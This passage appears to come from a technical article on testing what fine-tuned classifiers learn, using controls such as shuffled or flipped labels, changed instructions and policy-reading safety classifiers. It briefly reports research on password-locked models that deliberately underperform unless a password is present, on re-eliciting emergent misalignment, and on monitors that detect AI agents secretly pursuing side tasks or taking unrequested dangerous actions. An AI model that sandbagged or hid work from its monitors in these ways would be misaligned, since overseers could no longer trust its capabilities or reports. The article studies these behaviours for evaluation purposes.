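Similarity inside the model may be a better guide than similarity of wording. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 and tried many system prompts on each. For every prompt, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the training prompts. In the smaller model, how often suppressed capital letters came back had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this similarity and −0.24 with the similarity between the prompts' texts. The gap was smaller for emergent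 misalignment, at 0.89 for internal states and 0.67 for text. These correlations come from a single family of models and do not prove that the internal state causes the behaviour. But the terminal company could use the same comparison to check whether a placebo is as close to its training prompts as it looks.

### Five controls for the urgent-message classifier

The first four controls below need only the finished classifier and new test prompts. The fifth needs another training run.

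| Control | What the company does | Possible cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Replaces the six examples with a passage on cleaning the terminal | The prompt became shorter |
| Examples from another task | Uses six film reviews, labelled 1 if favourable and 0 if not | The pattern of texts and labels disappeared |
| Shuffled labels | Keeps the six messages, but labels the invoice request 1 and the dead terminal 0 | These particular texts disappeared |
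| Swapped notes | Puts "Emailed the March invoice" under the message about failed payments | The employee's note disappeared |
| Varied wording in training | Trains with hundreds of versions of the instruction and headings | The model attached its rule to one wording |

If a control brings accuracy back to about 91, the model did not need the correct information in the deleted text. If accuracy stays near 72, the cause in the last column is unlikely to explain the fall. The controls are most informative together, as these invented scores for the copy trained with examples show:

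| Test prompt | Model reads the examples | Model needs the layout | Model needs these six texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six examples | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| No examples | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Passage on cleaning | 72 | 74 | 72 |
| Labelled film reviews | 71 | 89 | 73 |
| Six examples, shuffled labels | 60 | 90 | 90 |

A model with the scores in either of the last two columns has learned the rule. It still applies the rule when the labels in the prompt contradict it, so it cannot be reading the rule off the prompt. The company should run the untrained model on the same prompts to check that it doesn't also score 90. Without the shuffled labels, someone who saw that the model in the last column scored 73 with the film reviews would probably conclude that it relied on what the examples say about urgency.

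Real results are likely to fall in between. If accuracy with the film reviews were 84, the company could attribute 7 points of the fall (91 − 84) to the content of the examples and 12 points (84 − 72) to the unfamiliar prompt. This split is approximate because film reviews can also distract the model.

Solved examples can lower accuracy even when they are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 32 solved examples of sentiment classification to models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. They rewrote the examples with negations such as "I can't say ... that this film is wonderful" and corrected the labels to match. When they rewrote every example, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 56.9 per cent. Accuracy fell only slightly when they instead replaced the example texts with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The company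 should therefore try neutral sentences in the same layout as well as film reviews, and take examples from more than one other task.

### Shuffled labels in practice

The terminal company's prompt has three examples with each label, so there are 20 ways to arrange the labels. All six labels are correct in one arrangement, and all six are wrong in another. Four are correct in nine arrangements, and two are correct in the other nine. A single shuffle therefore gives a prompt that is mostly right or mostly wrong. The company should test the 18 mixed arrangements and average the results, so that half the labels are correct overall.

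Even then, shuffled labels add wrong information as well as removing correct information, so a model that uses its prompt can do worse than it would with no examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports this for the extreme case in which every label is inverted. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.5 per cent over eight classification tasks with no examples, 79.3 with eight correct ones and 52.8 with eight inverted ones. A contradictory prompt is also unfamiliar to a model whose training examples were always right, which is why Malu and colleagues treated theirs as a stress test. A high score with shuffled labels is therefore easier to interpret than a low one.

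Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used this control on models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The models had to identify which of 64 intents a user's request expressed, and a search program supplied labelled requests similar to the new one. The researchers separately replaced the intent names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on; swapped the examples for less similar ones with the same labels; and shuffled the labels among the examples.

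Shuffling lowered accuracy the most. The drop grew with the number of shuffled examples and was larger for the larger model. Shuffling left the layout, the texts and the set of labels unchanged, so the models must have been using the link between each text and its label. Accuracy still stayed well above chance, probably because the intent names are meaningful in themselves.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, that random labels barely matter. The results may differ because an example that closely matches the input carries much more information about the right answer when there are 64 classes than a random example does when there are two. The terminal company has two classes and six fixed examples, so its classifier may not behave like the models in either paper.

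### Notes from other messages

The classifier trained with notes scored 97 with the right note and 74 with none. As an equivalent control for the employees' notes, the company can shuffle them among its 1,000 test messages and keep everything else the same. Half the messages are urgent, so about half of all messages will get a note from a message with the same label, and the rest will get one that points to the wrong answer.

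Suppose the classifier then scores 96 on the first group and 40 on the second. The messages were split at random, so the gap of 56 points must come from the notes. If it instead scores 90 and 89, it needs a note to be present but takes its answer from the message. In that case, the missing notes caused the score of 74, and the classifier had learned to judge urgency.

### Varied wording in training

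For the last control, the company trains a new copy on prompts that use several hundred versions of its instruction. Many of these prompts also replace "Message" and "Label" with other headings, but all of them keep the six examples. If the new copy scores 88 without the examples, the company's fixed wording probably caused much of the old copy's drop in accuracy. As with any retraining, the new copy may also have learned something different.

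Wei and colleagues found that varying the prompt in training raised average accuracy on new prompts from 81.9 to 87.6 per cent and cut the average standard deviation between prompts from 4.8 points to 1.6. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, however, the gap between the best and worst prompts remained at 40 to 57 per cent of performance with every training method compared. Those models had to handle new tasks as well as new prompts, so the terminal company can expect a smaller gap. Varying the wording also leaves some cues unchanged. Riché and Warncke point out that a model can learn to associate a behaviour with the special tokens that mark where each part of a conversation begins and ends.

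If the copy trained with varied wording still scores 72 when the prompt has no examples, the unfamiliar prompt could still be the cause, because all its training prompts contained examples. The company could add some prompts without examples to the training data, much as *Don't Inoculate Everything* paired clean training data with an ordinary prompt. But the classifier would then also learn urgency from messages whose prompts have no examples, as the company's other copy did.

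A little further training avoids this problem. The company could briefly train the finished classifier that scored 72 on 50 labelled messages, with no examples in the prompt, then do the same with the untrained model. If the first reaches 88 and the second only 74, the 50 labels were too few to teach the rule, so the first model had very likely learned it already.

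## Whether the labels taught anything new

The copy of the terminal company's classifier that was trained without examples or notes scored 90 per cent, against 70 for the untrained model, so it passes the removal test. But the labels may still have taught it little. Perhaps the untrained model could already recognise a customer who cannot take card payments, and training only taught it that the company calls this "urgent".

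Researchers use the term "elicitation" for training that brings out an ability the model already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with teaching, in which training gives the model predictive structure it lacked. The difference matters to the company because, if training only elicited an ability, a few dozen labels or a better instruction might have worked as well as several thousand labels.

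### Film reviews, urgent messages and coin tosses

The following three tasks use the same two answers but differ in how much the model has to learn from the labels. In the first, the model labels film reviews 1 if favourable and 0 if not. Pre-training included many reviews, often next to a star rating, so the model learns little from the labels except which digit stands for which opinion.

The model probably understands both "urgent" and "cannot take card payments", but it needs the labels to learn that the company equates them.

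As an example of an arbitrary rule, suppose that 400 shops start each message with their name, and that the company assigned each shop to office 0 or office 1 by tossing a coin once per shop. Pre-training doesn't help predict the office, so the labels have to supply one bit for each shop, or 400 bits in all.

Donoway and colleagues measure this quantity as excess description length (EDL). For each of the n training items, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that item. They add these up and subtract what the finished model would lose on n new items:

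EDL = (sum of the losses before training on each item) − n × (final test loss)

A model that memorises the coin tosses perfectly loses 1 bit the first time it meets each shop and nothing afterwards, so its EDL is 400 bits. On film reviews, the loss might fall steadily from 0.6 bits to 0.2 over the first 20 reviews and then stay there. The average excess over those 20 is 0.2 bits, which makes an EDL of 4. For urgent messages, a steady fall from 0.9 to 0.4 over 600 messages would give 150. (The last two figures are invented.)

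EDL does not show which rule the model learned. A classifier that has learned to look for the word "immediately" also predicts new labels better than before and has a positive EDL.

### How sharp the distinction is

Donoway and colleagues report that in elicitation, the EDL per training item falls from the start as the dataset grows, while in teaching it may rise at first, because the model needs several pieces of the task before any of them help. They found these patterns in arithmetic and reasoning tasks with several model families. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, a task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

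That is good evidence of a real difference between teaching and elicitation, but not of a sharp boundary. The same task can be teaching for one model and elicitation for another, and most tasks probably involve some of each. Bornschein and colleagues' even-or-odd task, which a model learned from about 100 labelled strings, is hard to classify. The model must have encountered odd and even numbers in pre-training, so the strings may have taught it only to keep count in this format. Whether that is a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

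Whether the labels taught the model anything new also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. A model may answer correctly after a page of reasoning but incorrectly when it has to answer in one token. Training that closes this gap teaches the model something useful if it has to answer in one token, but nothing if it can reason first.

Donoway and colleagues argue that elicitation is fast because one label can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule. Suppose the model has eight equally likely senses of "urgent", which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and a certain message is urgent under only one of them. A label of 1 would rule out the other seven and supply all 3 bits. But that label has only a one-in-eight chance, and a label of 0 rules out just one sense, so the label supplies 0.54 bits on average. A label with two possible values can never supply more than 1 bit on average,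 so the paper is wrong to say that the information a label shares with the rule can equal the whole uncertainty about the rule. The practical point still holds, because a handful of labels is enough to choose among a few candidates.

### Writing the rule down

The easiest test is to give the untrained model a better instruction. The table shows what the company might see in the three tasks, with no examples or notes in any prompt. The figures are invented, except those for the shops, which are calculated by assuming perfect recall of every shop seen in training.

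| | Film reviews | Urgent messages | Shop's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short instruction | 95 | 70 | 50 |
| Untrained, rule written out | 95 | 85 | 50 |
| Trained on 20 labels | 96 | 73 | 52 |
| Trained on 400 labels | 96 | 84 | 82 |
| Trained on 4,000 labels | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Trained on 20 flipped labels | 30 | 35 | 52 |
| Trained on 4,000 flipped labels | 96 | 90 | 100 |

Adding a one-sentence definition to the prompt raises the untrained model's score on urgent messages from 70 to 85. That is 15 of the 20 points gained in training, so the model could already mostly apply the rule without any labels. A model given only the short instruction did still learn the definition from the labels. For the shops, the only instruction that would help is the full list of coin tosses, which is the same information as the labels.

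A low score with a good instruction does not prove that a model lacks the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. One seven-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor code of a much smaller model whenever the password was absent. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions restored most of its coding ability. An evaluator who had tried only instructions would have concluded that the model could not program.

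An untrained model can also look worse than it is because it favours one of the two answers. The company can correct for this by using 100 labelled messages to choose a better score threshold, and then compare the untrained and trained models again. Any gain from training that disappears can be achieved by changing the threshold alone, however many labels the training used.

### Accuracy against the number of labels

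In the table, accuracy on film reviews stops rising after 20 labels, while accuracy on the shops depends on how many of them the model has seen. If all shops write equally often, about 63 per cent of them appear at least once in 400 messages. The model gets those right and guesses the rest, which gives 0.63 + 0.37/2, or 82 per cent. A company can plot its own accuracy against the number of labels to see which of the two cases it resembles.

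A quick rise in accuracy during fine-tuning suggests that the labels elicited an ability the model already had, but a model can also learn an easy shortcut from a few labels. A slow rise is weak evidence that the labels taught something new, because a badly chosen learning rate can also cause one.

Researchers can limit the number of trainable parameters instead of the number of labels. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned model. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, so most of what the model needed to close half the gap must already have been in its other weights.

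### Shuffled labels in training

The company could also shuffle the labels among its training messages and train a fresh copy on the result. Shuffling keeps the share of 1s the same but breaks the link between labels and messages. This is a different test from shuffling the labels of the six examples in a prompt. The idea goes back to Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. One network got 100 per cent of its training pictures right in both cases. On new pictures, it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, when guessing would score about 10 per cent.

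High accuracy on training items is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a rule. The experiment also does not imply that networks merely memorise when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out the puzzle that networks flexible enough to fit noise still do well on natural data.

If the company's shuffled copy scores about 50 on new messages, the gain to 90 depended on the link between messages and labels. That rules out, for example, the explanation that the model only learned the right proportion of 1s. It doesn't separate elicitation from teaching, because shuffled labels would ruin both a film-review classifier and the list of shops. If the shuffled copy instead scores 76, up from 70, those 6 points probably came from a better threshold.

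Training on shuffled labels still changes the model's weights, so a shuffled run is not a neutral baseline. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels and then trained again on new pictures sometimes learned better than fresh networks and sometimes worse. A score below 70 could therefore mean only that the training damaged an ability the model started with.

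Hewitt and Liang introduced a more structured version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal states to find out, for example, whether those states encode parts of speech. A probe might succeed simply by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. To check, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, labelled the whole text accordingly, and trained the probe on that. They then calculated

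selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so a model can learn the tags and apply them correctly to new text, unlike Zhang and colleagues' labels. The coin tosses for the shops are a control task in this sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

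The method has drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a look-up table with no trained parameters solves the control task almost perfectly, failing only on words that are not in the table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed language model had random weights. The score therefore depends on the language model as well as the probe, which undermines its use as a measure of the probe alone.

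Because fine-tuning may change the whole model, a control task is best treated as a test of what a fine-tuned classifier *could* memorise. Suppose the company gives each shop a random label, trains a model on old messages and gets 82 per cent on new ones from the same shops. Part of the urgency classifier's 90 per cent could then come from memorising which shops tend to have emergencies. But the classifier may not rely on this even if it could, so the selectivity of 8 points does not mean that only 8 points are genuine. Testing it on shops that were absent from training would show how much it relies on memorised shops.

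### Flipped labels and the Navigate task

Shuffling the labels destroys their information, but flipping them (exchanging every 0 and 1) preserves it. If the model could not predict the labels before fine-tuning, flipped labels are as easy to learn as true ones, and the two curves coincide, as they do for the shops in the table. If it could already do the task, it starts below chance on the flipped labels. For example, a model that labels 95 per cent of film reviews correctly before fine-tuning scores 5 per cent against flipped labels. The gap between the curves at small numbers of labels is therefore a sign of what the model could do before fine-tuning.

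Bornschein and colleagues ran this test on Navigate, the walking-directions task, using the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In the flipped version, the model had to answer "No" if the walk led back to the start and "Yes" if it did not. Every method began below chance. With fewer than ten labelled items, fine-tuning without examples scored higher than the methods that put solved examples in the prompt, but only because it was closer to guessing. The other methods were solving the puzzle and then giving the opposite answer. With more labels, the model without fine-tuning still did badly, even with solved examples, while both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, especially the kind with examples in the prompt.

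They then began every training and test prompt with an instruction that included the words "All answers are flipped! Yes is No and No is Yes!" Both kinds of fine-tuning improved considerably. So part of what the models had learned from the labels was that the answers were flipped, which a sentence could convey just as well.

The experiment covers one task with about 150 training labels, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It does show how to interpret success with flipped labels. A model that reaches 90 per cent accuracy on them must have learned something from the labels, because it previously tended to give the opposite answers. But it may have learned only one bit of information, that it should reverse its answers.

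### Labels called "Horizontal" and "Vertical"

The names of the labels can also reveal the task. A model asked to choose between "Positive" and "Negative" can guess that the task is about sentiment. If the labels have arbitrary names and the instruction doesn't mention the task, the model has to infer the task from the labelled items.

A small experiment from about late 2024, a follow-up to *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time. The training data were 256 tweets, half positive, with a prompt that asked the model only to "evaluate" the text. The experiment used four pairs of labels for positive and negative tweets, respectively: "1" and "0"; "Positive" and "Negative"; "0" and "1" (the reverse of the usual order); and "Horizontal" and "Vertical". Each pair had three training runs.

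All four codings carried over to French translations of the prompt and the tweets, although the training data contained no French. The labels evidently named a distinction between positive and negative that the model could already make. A newly learned rule might also carry over to French, since models represent many meanings similarly across languages. But 256 tweets are far too few to teach sentiment from scratch, and GPT-4o-mini could classify sentiment when asked in plain words.

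In another test, the prompt asked for the opposite of the model's evaluation. Only the models trained with "1" and "0" or with "Positive" and "Negative" ever did so. The others still gave almost all their probability to the two permitted answers, so they still followed the answer format. With the less natural codings, training seems to have produced a fixed link from tweet to token that the instruction could not reverse. This is an old result from a single small model, and it uses each run's best point, so the difference between codings may not hold for current models.

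The terminal company could test how much its instruction contributes by replacing "urgent" in the prompt with a made-up word and training again. If the new copy also reaches 90, the labels alone are enough to identify the rule. If it stops at 80, the everyday meaning of "urgent" accounted for the difference. The company can also change the answer tokens after training. Martin and Roger found that classifiers trained to answer "0" or "1" did just as well when the prompt asked for "yes" or "no", so training had improved more than the choice of digit.

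### Labels from the model's own reasoning

All these tests assume that a gain from training has to come from something in the labels, whether a rule, a definition or a single bit. Martin and Roger report two results that undermine this assumption. In one, they trained a model on 25,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment, then asked it to spot transcripts in which an AI secretly works on a mathematics problem while answering a biology question. It did surprisingly well, though film reviews contain no information about hidden mathematics. They attribute this partly to the original model's poor calibration on those transcripts. But their measure depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts, which doesn't change when all the scores move up or down, so the training must also have improved the ranking.

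In the experiment with the more striking result, they had a model label a dataset after reasoning about each item, then trained it to give the same labels in one token, without reasoning. They used the improved model to relabel the data, trained on the new labels, and repeated the cycle five times. Performance rose with every round and eventually approached that of a model trained on the true labels, both when the model answered immediately and when it reasoned first.

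No true label entered the training data at any point. Each label ŷ was the output of some procedure g applied to the item x, the model's original weights θ and random numbers r:

ŷ = g(x, θ, r)

Anyone with the dataset and the original model could have produced these labels without knowing any correct answers. So given x and θ, ŷ contains no further information about the true label. The model improved anyway, probably because it learned to quickly reach answers that had previously taken a long chain of reasoning. Training on many labels may also have averaged out some of its random mistakes.

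A rise in the classifier's score from 70 to 90 per cent after fine-tuning does not show that the labels supplied any new information. They may have served mainly as practice in using information the model already had.

Martin and Roger's models did get some outside information in other ways. The prompts explain what counts as a match, often at length, and Martin and Roger chose the learning rate by its results on a test set with true labels. The method also cannot correct a mistaken idea of the task. On the coin tosses, accuracy would stay at 50 per cent. On the company's messages, with the short instruction, five rounds would probably make the model apply the everyday sense of "urgent" more consistently, including to messages from angry customers whose terminals work.

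The terminal company can use self-labelling as a control. The untrained model labels the archive after reasoning, and the company trains a copy on those labels and compares it with the copy trained on the staff's labels. Suppose the self-labelled copy scores 74 with the short instruction and 89 with the definition written out, while the copy trained on the staff's labels scores 90. The staff's labels would then add 16 points for a company that had never written down its definition, but about 1 point for one that had. On 1,000 test messages, a 1-point difference could be chance.

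## Whether the classifier still reads its instructions

The terminal company's best classifier scores 90 per cent with only an instruction and a message in its prompt. Suppose the accounts department also wants to use it and changes the instruction to "Give the label 1 if a message is about an invoice and 0 if it is not." The classifier may go on answering 1 for dead terminals and 0 for invoices. If it does, it has learned its labels so thoroughly that a new instruction makes no difference. This is the opposite problem from that of a classifier that depends too much on its prompt and copies its answers from the examples.

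### Two rules that fit every label

Let I be the instruction and x the message. In training, the model could learn to do what the instruction asks, so that its answer is a function of both, f(I, x). It could also learn to check whether the customer can take payments and take no account of the instruction, so that its answer is a function of the message alone, g(x). Every training prompt contained the same instruction, I₀, and therefore

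f(I₀, x) = g(x)

for every training message. The two rules have the same loss, and more labels with the same instruction would not favour either of them.

Removing the examples or the notes cannot distinguish between these rules, because the instruction is still I₀ in every test prompt. The company has to change the instruction and keep the messages. It also needs messages for which the old and new instructions require different answers. Suppose the old question is whether a message is urgent and the new one is whether it is about an invoice. If 500 of the company's 1,000 test messages are urgent, 150 are about invoices and 10 are both, the two answers agree for 370 messages. A classifier that applied the old rule perfectly would then score only 37 per cent on the new question, which would make the fault obvious. But if the new question were whether the customer wants a phone call, the answers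 might agree for 800 messages. The same classifier would then score 80 per cent, and the fault would be easy to miss.

A stricter method is to take the messages for which the two questions have different correct answers, ask both questions about each one, and count the message only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that ignores the instruction gives the same answer to both questions, so it always gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50 per cent, but its score on pairs is 0, compared with an average of 25 per cent for random guessing. The company should also run the model from before fine-tuning on the same pairs, in case the new question is too hard for it.

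### A harm classifier asked who is French

Martin and Roger changed the instructions of classifiers built from three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. One training set had 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help causing cyber harm. Another covered chemical harm in the same way.

Rewording the criteria didn't change performance, and neither did the earlier switch from "0" and "1" to "yes" and "no". The fine-tuned model also answered individual items more consistently across the two formats than the original model did. These results are reassuring about unfamiliar prompts, but they don't show which rule the model learned, because a paraphrase keeps the question the same and performance should therefore stay the same under both rules.

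Two faults appeared when the new prompt had a different meaning. Martin and Roger call the first "overflowing". A model trained to recognise cyber harm also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt covered only cyber attacks. The harmless conversations in its training data were about topics such as defending computers. If no conversation about another kind of harm was labelled 0, the labels fitted "harmful" just as well as "harmful and about computers".

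Part of the overflow may come from the wording of the training prompt. The paper describes that prompt as specific to cyber harm, but the version in its appendix tells the model to block "requests seeking to harm systems or people", which could reasonably include requests about chemical weapons.

The second fault is "sticking". The researchers trained a model to classify harm, then asked it "is the user French?" about conversations like those in its training data. It kept answering yes for the harmful ones. The model had answered correctly before training, so the training caused the fault.

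The evidence for both faults is a chart of the model's confidence, measured as the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The chart shows that the faults occur, but not how often they would occur in other classifiers.

Sticking also depends on the items. The cyber-harm classifier did well on transcripts of AI agents doing coding tasks when it was given a new question, whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested. Without training on such transcripts, it improved 75 per cent as much as it would have with direct training on them. Martin and Roger suggest that the transcripts were too unlike the training conversations for sticking to arise. A test that changes both the items and the instruction can therefore miss sticking.

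A general test of instruction following might also fail to show whether a classifier still uses its instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.854 on IFEval, a standard test of this ability, before training on 42,000 cyber-harm conversations and 0.856 afterward.

### Training on other instructions afterwards

Further training on ordinary instructions and answers largely corrected both faults and made the model only slightly worse at its original classification task. The order of the two kinds of training affects how much of the classifier's improvement survives. In a separate experiment, Martin and Roger combined 3,000 labelled transcripts with 200,000 ordinary instructions, whose answers averaged 4,000 tokens. A shuffled batch of 64 items would contain about one transcript, and its label would be one token among some 250,000 in the average loss. Shuffling did dilute the effect of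 the classification training. When they did all the classification training first, its benefits survived the instruction training in all three sizes of model. In a test on the smallest model, multiplying the classification loss by 125 also reduced the dilution.

The Qwen3 models wrote the answers for their own instruction training, so that this stage would not also teach them a new writing style. This added about 800 million tokens of text to 3,000 labels, which is a lot for a company that only needs to classify messages.

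The terminal company could instead train the model on several questions about its own messages, such as whether a message is urgent, whether it concerns an invoice or whether the sender wants a call. Each message should appear with more than one question. If the urgency question always came with messages from shops and the invoice question always came with messages from accountants, the model could tell from the message which question to answer and would still not need to read the instruction.

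### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Long before these experiments, researchers doubted whether models read their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. They wrote more than 30 prompts for the task. Some asked the right question, some asked a different one, and some only put an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes, between the two sentences.

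Models trained on 4 to 256 labelled sentence pairs learned as fast with an irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. Each run used a single prompt throughout, so the labels alone could teach the task, but one would expect a clear instruction to speed up learning. Most of the models learned much more slowly with no text between the sentences, so they were not simply skipping it.

The answer words mattered more than the instruction. With 32 labelled sentence pairs, the median accuracy of a small model called ALBERT was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that.

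T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, was instruction-tuned on other tasks and given no labelled pairs, so labels cannot explain its results. It scored 78 per cent when the prompt was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so following the prompt would have meant answering yes every time and scoring 52.7 per cent. When a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the question, the model scored 72 per cent. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing so well with such a prompt.

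Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues tested people for *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). They collected 597 responses from online workers, each of whom saw only one test item before the control questions. When an irrelevant remark separated the two sentences, people, like the models, tended to judge whether the second followed from the first. With the Middle English complaint, people scored 79 per cent and the four models scored between 67 and 83 per cent. The models' success with irrelevant prompts therefore doesn't show that they read differently from people.

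People and models did differ when the prompt clearly asked for something else. The researchers had chosen these items by hand so that the right answer to the question in the prompt was always the wrong answer to the usual one. People mostly answered the question they were asked. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to go on judging whether one sentence followed from the other, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its results varied a lot between prompts. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it did the usual task every time, as did T0++. (There were only five items for each misleading prompt, so a score for any one of them is rough.)

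For the terminal company, deleting the instruction or replacing it with small talk is therefore a poor test, because a model that follows its prompt closely might still look for urgent messages without being told to. A clear instruction that requires the opposite answer avoids this problem.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked what models learn from instructions during training. They fine-tuned versions of a 770-million-parameter T5 model on hundreds of tasks, each with a definition and solved examples, and tested them on 119 new tasks. For some versions, they cut the definitions of classification tasks down to a list of possible labels and deleted the definitions of other tasks. These models did almost as well as those trained with full definitions. Models whose training prompts contained examples with wrong answers also did about as well as models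 whose prompts contained correct examples, as long as there were no more than 50 training items per task.

Much of the gain came from learning which answers were allowed. With one training item per task, the share of answers that were valid labels rose from 27 to 97 per cent. Accuracy on classification tasks rose from about 13 to 43 per cent, close to the 42.6 per cent scored by picking a valid label at random. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52 per cent, so the models eventually learned more than which labels were valid.

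These results don't show that models trained with full definitions ignore them. The models trained with shortened definitions were also tested with them, and every prompt in that comparison included two solved examples, from which a model could work out the task. All the models did worse when wrong answers were put into the examples at test time, so the models were using the examples. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on varied instructions, without training it further on these tasks. Shortening the definitions lowered its accuracy on classification from 45.1 to 41.7 per cent, and its score on tasks requiring written answers from 44.4 to 34.8.

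In a small experiment described earlier, the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini for the opposite of its evaluation. The results suggest that the choice of answer words can also affect whether a fine-tuned model still follows its instructions.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Some classifiers are useful only if they follow the prompt. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms have different rules about what to allow, and change them often. They would like to edit a written policy instead of training a new classifier each time.

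*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early model of this kind, developed at Meta. Its prompt lists categories of unsafe content, and the model classifies a conversation as unsafe if it falls into any of them. If every training prompt had contained the full list, the model could have learned to recognise unsafe conversations without using the list. So for some training examples, the developers deleted every category the conversation violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

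This gives the two rules different losses. Suppose a conversation is labeled "unsafe" in half of its prompts and "safe" in the other half. A model that ignores the list can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69, while a model that uses the list can bring the loss close to zero. Even if the label changes in only one prompt out of twenty, ignoring the list results in an average loss of at least 0.20.

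Inan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard on prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. The model scored 0.837 with its usual categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's, on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Adding descriptions and a few solved examples raised the score to 0.872. They take these results as evidence that the model adapts well to a new policy. But the gain of 0.010 from changing the categories is hard to interpret, because the two policies agree about most content, so a model that ignored the change would also have scored well.

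Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, went further by training a model on policies that contradict each other. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, then made stricter and looser versions. For some subjects they also removed single definitions, which gave roughly 15 to 25 versions in all. The same text could therefore be a violation under one version and acceptable under another. Their nine-billion-parameter model outputs a single token, 0 or 1. On texts and policy versions kept out of training, it reached F1 scores of 91 per cent for hate speech and 73 per cent for harassment, while GPT-4o reached 87 and 30.

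The method needs policies that people interpret the same way. If a policy only prohibits "offensive content", a model can apply a general concept of offensiveness and still get most labels right. The test policies were also variations on the same seven subjects, and an F1 score does not measure how often the model changed its answer when the policy changed.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy and reason about it before they answer. In one test, the prompt contained several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* that the larger model scored 46.3 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for the model it was built from. Fine-tuning on labels can therefore make a model better at applying written policies.

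### Deleting one rule from the list

Studies from 2026 test this ability more directly and find that many policy-reading classifiers are weak at it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that violated a policy and deleted only the rule they violated, so the right answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to read policies, correctly changed its answer for 36 per cent of the texts. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so for 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it could reason first. Changing the order of the rules, which should have no effect, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on another dataset from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent.

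Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" the ability to reason about them. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because Qwen3-4B is not the model that was fine-tuned to make DynaGuard-8B. Qwen3-4B was also poor at finding violations with the full policy in its prompt, with an F1 score of 26.9 against DynaGuard's 56.6. Unless the researchers counted only texts that a model had first called unsafe, a tendency to answer "safe" would have raised Qwen3-4B's score in the comparison.

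Counting pairs avoids this problem. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, did so with 265 images, each of which came with seven or eight sets of policies on average. A medical photograph, for example, might be acceptable on an educational site and not on one for families. A model gets credit only if it handles the change of policy correctly:

| Model | Accuracy | Score on pairs |
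|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4 did far worse on pairs than a coin would, so it must have given the same answer under both policies nearly every time. (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer their makers' newest models.)

Song and colleagues trained their own model on such pairs. Besides the usual loss, they used

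pair loss = max(0, m − [s(block | strict policy) − s(block | lenient policy)])

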